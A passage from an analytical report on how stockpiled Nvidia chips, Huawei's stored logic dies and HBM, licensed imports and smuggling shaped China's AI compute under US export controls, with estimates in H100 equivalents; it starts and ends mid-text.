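If some chips still arrive after the ban, the country's share of new installations has to be subtracted from its stock shares with and without the stockpile before taking their ratio. For the example country, with 15% of world compute and 3% of new installations, a 20% larger stock then delays the decline by 2.6 months, compared with 2.1 months if no chips arrive.

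The formula also assumes that early purchases leave the world total unchanged, which is realistic during a shortage. IFP, a Washington think tank that campaigned against the H20 sales, argued in 2025 that demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply. On that view, every H20 made for China used factory capacity that could have produced a faster chip for someone else.

### The A100 in 2022

The US government restricted A100 sales to China in August 2022, before the general rule in October, but let some shipments continue, which gave buyers time. In September, South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported that industry insiders expected companies to stockpile, and that the carmaker Xpeng already had years of reserves. The claim about Xpeng came from a social media post by its chairman, He Xiaopeng, who had an interest in reassuring investors.

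Even if the claim is true, it describes what Xpeng needed for its own plans. A company that wants its computing power to grow as fast as the world's, at 2.5× a year, needs more than six times its starting stock after two years. A reserve that would cover years of a company's own plans can therefore keep it competitive for only a few months.

Nobody has published a count of the A100s that Chinese companies bought ahead of the ban. The closest to a national figure is in TechPowerUp (2023), which cited a Chinese report that ByteDance had ordered $1 billion of Nvidia chips so far that year, about as much as the whole Chinese tech industry had spent on them in fiscal 2022. At $10,000 a chip, the price implied by A800 orders in 2023, $1 billion buys 100,000 chips as fast as the A100, or about 32,000 H100e. If Chinese spending grew 2.3× a year through fiscal 2022, like Nvidia's installed base, all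 purchases through that year would total about 57,000 H100e.

By those rough numbers, buying an extra year's worth of A100s before the ban would have delayed the ban's effect by about five months. The turnover rate behind that estimate fits the later data, since the A100 generation's share of Nvidia's installed computing power halved about every nine months from mid-2023 to the end of 2024.

### The A800 and H800 in 2023

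Allen (2025), a researcher at the think tank CSIS, testified to Congress in *DeepSeek* that US officials had assumed Nvidia would need years to design a special chip for China. Instead, Nvidia slowed the links on finished A100s by blowing fuses in the chip, which let Chinese companies keep buying legally for another year.

The Financial Times' *China's internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions* (9 August 2023) described a rush to buy "amid concern US will soon clamp down". According to a summary of the story in the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery in 2023 at a cost of $1 billion, and another $4 billion of GPUs for 2024. The A800s provide 32,000 H100e. At the same price per unit of computing power, the 2024 orders would have provided about 126,000 H100e, but the ban took effect in November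 2023, so any A800s or H800s due for delivery in 2024 came too late.

Some of this was ordinary purchasing. Nvidia responded to the story by saying that internet companies spend billions a year on data centres and often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). Smaller firms were more open about their motives. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the startup 01.AI, said his company had stockpiled a lot of Nvidia chips, and Capital Brief's *China AI startup stockpiled Nvidia chips before ban* put the stockpile at 18 months' worth. Keeping pace with the world for 18 months would take about four times the starting stock, so 01.AI probably meant 18 months of its own planned use.

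The full year of legal sales mattered far more than any single order. Allen put Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the twelve months to October 2023 at more than $9 billion. If buyers had spent all of that on accelerators at the A800's price per unit of computing power, they would have bought about 280,000 H100e. The true figure is lower because Nvidia also sells gaming chips in China. If accelerators made up at least half the total, the year added between 140,000 and 280,000 H100e to a stock of perhaps 57,000. By the formula, that delayed the ban's effect by 15 to 21 months.

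### The H20 rush of early 2025

The H20 was legal when Chinese companies began stockpiling it. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent started preparing in 2024 for a possible ban, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a republished Nikkei Asia report. They asked Nvidia for about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025, but the ban came in April. One source valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion and said that several billion dollars' worth had shipped in time.

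IFP reported a larger order, 1.3 million H20s worth $16 billion, and estimated that China already had about one million. Both reports imply a price of about $12,000 per chip. If "several billion" means $3–6 billion, between 250,000 and 500,000 H20s arrived before the cut-off. At 0.15 H100e each, that is only 38,000–75,000 H100e.

The table estimates how long each episode delayed the effect of the controls, using a turnover rate of 1.02. The 2025 estimate counts the 2022 chips, the A800s and H800s, and the one million H20s as China's existing stock, for a total of 350,000–490,000 H100e. It excludes smuggled and Chinese-made chips, which would raise the starting stock and shorten the estimated delays.

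| Purchases | Chips | H100e | Months bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra year of A100s in 2022 (hypothetical) | 100,000 | 32,000 | 5 |
| A800s ordered for 2023 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 1–2 |
| All legal sales, November 2022 to October 2023 | not known | 140,000–280,000 | 15–21 |
| H20s delivered early in 2025 | 250,000–500,000 | 38,000–75,000 | 1–3 |
| All H20s requested in 2025 | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 3–4 |

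The buyers had asked for a year's supply, but even the full order would have delayed the ban's effect by only three or four months, because a year's purchases at the old rate are small compared with what the rest of the world installs in the following year. The two earlier estimates depend on an unverified report about Chinese spending, and a larger stock in 2022 would reduce them considerably.

### How much an H20 is worth

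The conversion to H100e understates the H20 for some work. Nikkei Asia reported that the H20 had 10% of the H100's performance for training and 20% for inference, whereas IFP considered it 20% faster than the H100 at inference. One million H20s would therefore match anywhere from 100,000 to 1.2 million H100s.

The disagreement about inference probably arises because a language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt at once, which requires a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory and the H100 about 3,350, so the H20 is about 20% faster when memory speed is the limit.

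To serve one user, a chip has to read the whole model from memory for each token. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, an H100 can do this about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so those are their maximum speeds in tokens per second. At two operations per parameter, the H100's processors could handle about 14,000 tokens per second and the H20's about 2,100, so most of that capacity is unused with one user.

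A chip can use more of its arithmetic capacity by answering many users in one pass through memory. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. With several hundred users, the H100 is almost seven times faster, which matches the ratio of their peak speeds. Real services need more users to reach that point, because the chip also has to fetch each user's conversation from memory. The H20 is therefore best at long conversations and fast individual answers, and worst at training and reading long prompts.

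Measuring chips by inference performance instead of raw computing power counts each H20 as 1.2 H100s rather than 0.15. This raises the estimated Chinese stock before the rush from 350,000–490,000 to roughly 1.4–1.5 million H100 equivalents. The time gained by stockpiling changes much less, because world inference capacity also grows faster than raw computing power. At Epoch AI's figure of 4.6× a year, the turnover rate is about 1.55. The H20s that arrived in early 2025 then gained China between one and a half and three months, and the whole million would have gained it nearly five months.

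### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek is the best-known user of chips bought before a ban. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Allen, and only four other companies in China had that many. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2023 that the firm had always wanted as much computing power as possible for larger experiments, so it does not seem to have bought the chips in anticipation of export controls.

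DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model reports that training took 2,788,000 GPU-hours on H800s. That is about 12 days on 10,000 H800s, or about four months on 1,000. The GPU-hour figure excludes the hundreds of experiments before the final training run, so it gives little idea of how many chips the company needed in total.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek had many H800s. Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out that many of DeepSeek's technical methods make sense for chips with slow links, and the H800 has slower links than the H100. DeepSeek could also have had H100s. Some Chinese media claimed that it trained its later R1 model on them, and the company would have had reason to hide this because selling H100s to China was never legal.

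SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated DeepSeek's holdings in January 2025 at 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, plus the A100s.

| Chip | Number | H100e | Legal to sell to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Until 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Until November 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Yes, at the time |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,700 | |

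More than half of the Hopper chips were H20s, which add little raw speed. If the estimate is right, lawful purchases made up about 64% of DeepSeek's computing power, and the H800s alone could have trained V3. The A100 and H800 figures fit the other evidence fairly well, but the H100 figure depends on unnamed sources.

Buying chips legally doesn't guarantee that using them is legal. IFP argued that the cluster that trained V3 probably broke the US rule against supplying supercomputers in China, and that the H20s on order would probably break it too. Soon afterwards, the US government stopped the H20 sales, citing the same rule.

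Allen, like Heim, attributes much of DeepSeek's success to the delayed effect of the controls, and considered its January 2025 models comparable to the best American ones of the previous summer. Eugene Lee, a Hong Kong engineer quoted in KrASIA's article, warned that China's most advanced AI work would suffer if its stocks of H100s and H800s ran out. Training doesn't use chips up, though, and at a yearly loss of 3%, DeepSeek would still have about 9,100 of 10,000 H800s after three years. The bigger problem is that a fixed stock becomes a smaller share of world compute as the total grows. If DeepSeek had bought nothing more, its 27,700 H100e would have gone from 0.4% of world compute at the start of 2025 to 0.14% a year later.

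### The H200s waiting in Hong Kong

By May 2026 the US had licensed about ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, but the Chinese government, whose planning agency had to approve each purchase, kept most of the chips out. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

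By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Beijing wanted most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 kept off the mainland and steered buyers towards Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many. In early November, a Reuters report carried by CNA, citing two people familiar with the matter, said about 600,000 were stored in Hong Kong. It attributed the delay in moving them to the mainland to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology. It also cited an earlier article in The Information, which suggested that total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, for training only, with Chinese processors preferred for inference.

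Each H200 counts as one H100e, so the waiting chips amount to 600,000 H100e, at least eight times what the H20 rush delivered. They don't count towards China's compute stock until someone switches them on. If China had two million H100e in service, a round number, bringing in all the waiting chips would delay the effect of the controls by about three months.

A boxed chip doesn't wear out, but its share of world compute shrinks as the total grows. At growth of 2.5× a year, it loses about 7% of its share each month and half in nine months. A chip that reached Hong Kong in mid-July had lost about a quarter of its share by mid-November. The 600,000 H200s equalled 3% of all the computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing at the recent pace, the same chips will equal 1.1% of the total at the end of 2026 and 0.4% a year later. Their relative weight falls even faster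 for long-running AI tasks.

The rest of the world is adding chips quickly. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% in a year. At an assumed $30,000 each, the waiting H200s are worth $18 billion, or about 15 days of those sales. Rubin chips, two generations newer than the H200, brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

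Waiting may have been profitable, because H200 rents rose so much in 2026. The price of an H200 in China is uncertain, though. The offer of more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server works out at more than 750,000 yuan per chip, but EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university's purchasing record of 21 October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each (about $65,000).

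It isn't clear who owns the chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the October quarter, which includes all licensed Hopper products, not only the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At $30,000 a chip, that is at most 80,000 H200s. Since few had shipped before mid-July, Nvidia or its distributors probably still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong.

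On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that she gave no reason. She did not say whether the halt covered chips already in Hong Kong. If Chinese buyers can still collect them, Beijing can let this stockpile into the mainland whenever it chooses, but the stockpile loses about 7% of its relative weight for each month Beijing waits.

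## Stored dies and memory that become chips after a ban

Huawei prepared for tighter controls by storing logic dies that TSMC had made in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. It kept turning them into Ascend accelerators after the United States restricted HBM in December 2024. The stored memory was enough for about 820,000 H100 equivalents, more than ten times what the H20 rush of early 2025 added. In September 2025 analysts expected the memory to run out within months and Huawei's output to fall. By the best available estimate, the number of chips it made nearly doubled instead, mainly because half of the new chips don't use HBM. Total computing power grew more slowly than the number of chips.

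### From parts to accelerators

A chip factory prints many copies of a logic die on a silicon wafer and sends the working ones to a packaging plant. A memory maker separately builds HBM stacks by piling up thin memory dies and connecting them vertically. Neither the logic dies nor the HBM stacks can do any AI work until the packaging plant mounts them side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon whose fine wires carry data between them.

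Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each. The older 910B has one die and four stacks. Some packages fail, and Epoch AI, in a 2026 report on Huawei, assumed that 80% work. A store of parts can then supply

910Cs = 0.8 × min(dies / 2, stacks / 8)

Each working 910C therefore uses up 2.5 dies and ten stacks on average. The scarcer part limits output, and the surplus of the other stays in storage.

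Stored parts keep a country's share of new installations higher until they run out, as in the earlier example with a 10% flow share. By then the country has almost as much compute as if it had bought finished chips at the start, but it had less in the meantime.

Stockpiling the scarcest part also makes other parts useful. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can produce logic dies, but they are useless without memory, so each stockpiled stack of Korean memory let Huawei use Chinese-made dies. However, older parts work only in older chip designs.

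### The two stores

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, which it obtained from TSMC in violation of US export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. If those wafers produced all 2.9 million dies, each die cost about $170.

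The second stockpile was about 13 million HBM stacks. Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western accelerator makers, and it sold the memory to Chinese customers who passed it on to Huawei.

Samsung shipped about seven million HBM stacks in a single month. The Bureau of Industry and Security made its rule effective on 2 December 2024 but gave HBM exporters 29 days, until 31 December, to comply. In 2022 it had kept its notice short to prevent stockpiling. Buyers had seen the 2024 restriction coming for months, so some of the orders probably predate the announcement. If Huawei received 80% of the seven million stacks, the share Epoch AI assumes for the whole stockpile, it had enough for 560,000 910Cs, or ten to eleven months of production at the 2025 pace.

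Patel and colleagues described the rule as covering memory more advanced than HBM2E, an older type. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, the rule covered every HBM stack then in production. The difference matters because most of the stockpile was HBM2E, and Chinese firms would have had little reason to rush to buy it if it had stayed legal.

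The table shows how many 910Cs each store could support by itself.

| Part | Stored | Needed per 910C | 910Cs, no losses | 910Cs, 80% working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC logic dies | 2.9 million | 2 | 1.45 million | 1.16 million |
| HBM stacks | 13 million | 8 | 1.6 million | 1.3 million |

By these numbers, the stockpiled dies would have run out before the memory. But SMIC could make more dies, while no Chinese company could make replacement memory in volume. Patel and colleagues calculated that 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025, would yield millions of Ascend dies. They expected the HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and the TSMC dies by mid-2026. No public count shows which stockpile ran out first, but memory limited output.

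Parts were also much cheaper to stockpile than chips. At $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory, the ten stacks and 2.5 dies needed for a working 910C cost about $2,800. Epoch AI counts a 910C as about 0.79 H100e, so the parts cost around $3,600 per H100e. An H20 at $12,000 costs $80,000 per H100e. The parts figure leaves out packaging and the H20 figure includes Nvidia's profit, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap.

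### The forecast for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000–300,000 910Cs. They predicted that Ascend output would fall in 2026, assuming no smuggling, and that Huawei couldn't make even one million Ascends without more foreign HBM.

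Epoch AI agrees on 2025, estimating 800,000 units, but estimates 1.5 million for 2026. In its model, the HBM stockpile runs out during 2026, a year later than in the forecast. The table divides its 2026 estimate by source of memory. In the H100e figures, each 950 chip counts as 0.51 and each 910C as 0.79.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
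| 910C | HBM stockpiled in 2024 | 280,000 | 220,000 |
| 910C | HBM saved by smuggling in 2025 | 150,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The forecast was wrong partly because the stockpile lasted longer than expected. Epoch AI assigns Huawei 10.4 million of the 13 million stacks and subtracts 7.6 million for the chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 910Cs. Applying the same assumptions to the SemiAnalysis output figures, which cover all of 2024, leaves only about 0.6 million stacks. So the two estimates differ largely over how many 2024 chips used stockpiled memory.

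Huawei had to use all of the leftover memory stacks in the 910C, because they were too small and too slow for the newer 950DT, which needs four faster 24-gigabyte stacks. It therefore kept making the 910C, its 2025 flagship, in 2026.

Smuggling also continued. Patel and colleagues had exposed a channel through which two distributors supplied China with non-working chips that had HBM attached, and they believed it had closed. Epoch AI estimated the smuggled volume by treating unusually high revenue at those distributors as HBM sales, a method it calls highly speculative. Chinese chipmakers relied increasingly on grey-market HBM and typically paid several times the foreign price, according to *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. This supports the idea that some smuggling continued, but doesn't show how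 much.

The 950PR accounts for the largest part of the error. Without it, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 750,000 units, about 7% below 2025, so the forecast was right that Huawei would make fewer chips with HBM. It was also close on domestic memory, since Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs is just under the forecast range of 250,000–300,000 chips, and a 950DT needs half as many stacks as a 910C. Leftover and smuggled memory prevented a collapse in the output of chips with HBM, and the 950PR more than made up for the small decline that remained.

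### How solid the 1.5 million is

Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is a model estimate, and half of it comes from a production target. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 950PRs during the year. It also cited a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months from starting a wafer to a finished, packaged Ascend, compared with three at TSMC for similar chips. SMIC would have to start a 950PR by about the end of April to finish it by the end of December, so any delay in expanding its capacity early in the year would have pushed chips into 2027.

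Huawei's earlier plans were smaller. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in total. Each chip in Epoch AI's mix has two logic dies, so 1.5 million chips need three million dies, nearly twice the planned maximum.

The disagreement about 910Cs may be mostly about timing. If Huawei made only 300,000 in 2025, as Bloomberg's report implies, then by Epoch AI's method it has enough stockpiled memory for 590,000 in 2026, almost exactly the planned number. Either way, the stored memory supports about 890,000 of the chips over the two years.

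Huawei's expected revenue provides another check on Epoch AI's chip figures. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, based on orders it had already received, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. At the start of the year, a 950PR card sold for about 60,000 yuan and a 910C board for about 90,000, according to The Standard. At those prices, and 6.7 yuan to the dollar, Epoch AI's 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in $12.5 billion. That is a good match for a rough calculation, but it doesn't cover the 950DT, which Huawei didn't plan to release until the fourth quarter.

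The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM are the most doubtful part of the estimate. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimated that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expected that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. Ordinary memory was earning higher margins than HBM, so CXMT had little commercial reason to switch faster. Epoch AI allowed for this gradual rise and for a five-month lag between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, which together cut its estimate of chips with domestic HBM by three-quarters.

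Even that may be too high. In September, TrendForce (2026) relayed a report that CXMT had begun making HBM3E, a more advanced type, on a small scale. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026), dated 25 November, reported that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume yet. If none of the 240,000 chips appear before 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to 1.26 million units, or about 760,000 H100e, still well above its 2025 output.

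### A chip without HBM

Huawei introduced the 950PR on 20 March 2026 and describes its memory, HiBL 1.0, as HBM, as does TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, which CXMT was already producing in large volumes. In a picture that supposedly shows the chip, the memory modules are too far from the logic dies for HBM. The 950PR's memory also delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, half the 910C's rate, although both chips hold 128 gigabytes. Huawei hasn't disclosed who makes the memory or how, so the LPDDR explanation remains an inference.

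Reading a prompt depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does, so Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts. A data centre can use 950PRs to read prompts and reserve its chips with HBM, which is scarce, for writing answers.

The 950PR has about half the H100's memory bandwidth and about half its arithmetic speed, so the ratio of the two is similar. The 950PR can read 1.6 bytes from memory for every thousand 8-bit operations, and the H100 can read 1.7. The 950PR's lower bandwidth matters when one chip has to answer a user quickly. For the model with 70 billion one-byte parameters used earlier, its limit is about 23 tokens per second, compared with 46 for the 910C and 48 for the H100. An operator can get more speed by spreading the model over more chips, but this requires more links, electricity and engineering.

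Patel and colleagues were too pessimistic about inference when they dismissed slower memory as a way round the HBM shortage. They judged it unsuitable for large-scale inference and for the reinforcement learning that developers use to train leading models. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services offered the model within hours of its release in April 2026. By then the 950PR was the main chip that China's largest technology companies were trying to buy, Tom's Hardware reported. V4 activates only about 37 billion of its up to one trillion parameters for each request, so the chip reads much less from memory per token than the model's full size suggests.

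Their doubts hold up better for training. Tom's Hardware expected companies that train large models on Chinese chips to face constraints until the 950DT arrived. Software has been an obstacle as well as memory. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, because Huawei's software was immature.

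### Units and computing power

Each new Ascend chip has less computing power than the 910C it replaces. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 chips have two of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI suggested that Huawei chose smaller dies because defects are more likely to ruin large ones, especially at SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. As its stock of Taiwanese dies ran down, Huawei gave up computing power per chip to get more working dies from each wafer.

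The table uses SemiAnalysis figures for 2025 and Epoch AI figures for 2026. It lists the 910B at half the 910C's speed and bandwidth.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend units | 805,000 | 1,500,000 | 1.9× |
| Computing power in H100e | 580,000 | 880,000 | 1.5× |
| Memory bandwidth, in H100s | 700,000 | 1,150,000 | 1.7× |
| Computing power with 4-bit numbers on the 950s, in H100e | 580,000 | 1,420,000 | 2.5× |

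Measured in H100e, output grew by about half while the number of chips nearly doubled. This comparison depends on the number format, as the last row shows. A 950 chip can do two quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, about as many as the H100 does with 8-bit numbers. For models that work well in 4-bit form, computing power rose faster than the number of chips. This may also explain why Tom's Hardware ranked the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch AI puts the 950 series at about half an H100.

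Even 1.5× growth in Huawei's output is too slow to keep up with the rest of the world. World installations were about 13 million H100e in 2025. If they grow 2.5× in 2026, Huawei's output would fall from about 4.4% of the total to 2.7%. The stored parts slowed the fall in China's share but did not produce the plateau described earlier.

The formula for finished chips gives a rough estimate of how long the stored memory delayed the ban's effect. If China has two million H100e in service, the round number also used in the estimate for the H200s in Hong Kong, and 820,000 of them depended on stored HBM, the delay is about six months. This is longer than the one to three months from the H20 rush but much shorter than the delay from the year of legal A800 and H800 sales. Without the stored HBM, Huawei might have designed the 950PR sooner, in which case the delay was shorter.

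Chip prices in China rose during 2026, which is weak evidence that the stockpile was running out. The 910C board went from about 90,000 to over 110,000 yuan by September, a 22% increase, and the 950PR rose by about a third, The Standard reported. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR has no HBM, the HBM shortage can't directly explain why its price rose faster. Strong demand from Chinese AI companies is the more likely cause. The 950DT, which needs new HBM, rose by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan.

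### Stored chipmaking equipment

Chipmaking machines postpone the effect of a control for longer than stored dies or memory do, because an etching machine can process wafers for many years, while an HBM stack goes into a single accelerator. The machines also take longer to start having this effect, because their owner has to install them and then learn to produce enough working chips.

The December 2024 rule also covered 24 new types of chipmaking tools, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Patel and colleagues reported that CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the US government to put it on the Entity List, which had still not happened by September 2025. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and became the world's fourth-largest buyer.

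Chinese companies also took advantage of differences between allies' rules. The United States often exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment controls because their governments have their own. Japan and the Netherlands often adopted matching restrictions about six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies placed rush orders in the meantime. Patel and colleagues also pointed out that restricted machines could reach China through third countries.

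This equipment helps explain why SMIC could take over from TSMC as the supplier of Ascend dies, and it gives CXMT a way to replace Samsung's memory, on which Huawei's output after 2026 largely depends. But stockpiled tools add capacity more slowly than world compute is growing. Patel and colleagues conservatively expected SMIC's advanced capacity to rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At that rate, a third more each year, SMIC would also need much better yields or faster designs to keep China's share of new compute from falling.

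## New chips that still reach China

China probably received about 6% of the new computing power installed worldwide in 2026, with a plausible range of 5% to 9%. This is China's flow share, and its share of the total stock moves towards it over time. More than half of China's new computing power came from Chinese factories, and the rest came from licensed imports, smuggling, and ordinary graphics cards that companies use for AI. Most of the uncertainty is about the amount smuggled.

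### Chips made in China

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, or 880,000 H100e. For comparison, the market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of the year, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship 62% more chips in the second half than in the first. That is possible, since it planned to release a new model in the fourth quarter. IDC also expects a busier second half across the Chinese market. It forecasts 19% growth in total accelerator shipments for the year, and its figures imply growth of only about 5% in the first half. If Huawei repeated its first half, it would ship about 1.14 million chips, or 670,000 H100e. Epoch AI's upper limit for Huawei, at the extremes of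 its confidence intervals, is 6% of Nvidia's output, or about 1.4 million H100e.

The other Chinese makers sell many chips with little computing power each. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, lists each maker's chip count and total H100 equivalents (H100e), which together give the average speed of its chips. The table multiplies those speeds by IDC's shipment figures. For Huawei, it uses the average speed of the chips in Epoch AI's 2026 mix.

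| Maker | Chips, first half of 2026 | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 572,000 | 0.59 | 336,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 141,000 | 0.15 | 21,000 |
| Cambricon | 100,000 | 0.26 | 26,000 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 80,000 | 0.13 | 10,000 |
| Hygon | 60,000 | 0.17 | 10,000 |
| Other makers except Nvidia | 377,000 | 0.19 | 71,000 |

The makers other than Huawei together shipped a third more chips than Huawei but only about 40% as much computing power. They probably added around 300,000 H100e over the whole year. The figure could be as low as 150,000 if many of the "other" chips came from AMD, or as high as 400,000 if the newest Chinese chips are much faster than the older ones that ChinaTalk counted.

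A more optimistic count gives nearly the same total. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese factories would make 3.5 million AI chips this year, about twice as many as last year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. If 1.5 million of those are Huawei's and the other two million are as fast as the smaller makers' average chip, the total is about 1.2 million H100e.

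### Licensed imports

Licensed imports could have been China's largest source of chips in 2026 but contributed almost nothing. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, models Nvidia selling China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. It calculates that the 2026 sales alone would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. Three million H200s would be about 9% of all the computing power added worldwide in 2026, more than China got from every other source.

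The US licences allowed much less than that. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the limit at 100,000 chips per company, while King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gave a reported cap of 75,000. The combined limit for the ten approved companies was therefore between 750,000 and one million chips.

By November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. If "several" means five, about 50,000 chips arrived. Even if all ten approved companies received 10,000 each, the total would be 100,000, or 3% of the number in McGuire's scenario. These totals exclude the much larger stock in Hong Kong, which Beijing has not yet let in.

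McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of Nvidia's H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That explanation looks weaker now, because Washington approved a better chip and Beijing still kept most shipments out. Beijing could have been holding out for the even faster Blackwell chips, but its stated wish to rely on domestic suppliers is enough to explain the refusal.

### Smuggled chips

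Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It estimates that 660,000 H100e of computing power was smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. No one can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results.

One way to estimate smuggling starts with court cases and press investigations. The alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling becomes public, with a median of 25%. If every allegation were true and exactly 25% of smuggling had become public, the total would be about 1.1 million H100e. The model's median estimate is lower, at 530,000, partly because it allows for false reports and for chips that never reached China.

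The other method starts with the market for these chips inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who don't use the open market. The result was 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Combining the two sets of evidence narrowed the range, which is reasonable if their errors are unrelated. But some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the published interval may be too narrow.

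The table compares estimates by year, with 90% ranges in brackets. The 2024 estimate in the second column is by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
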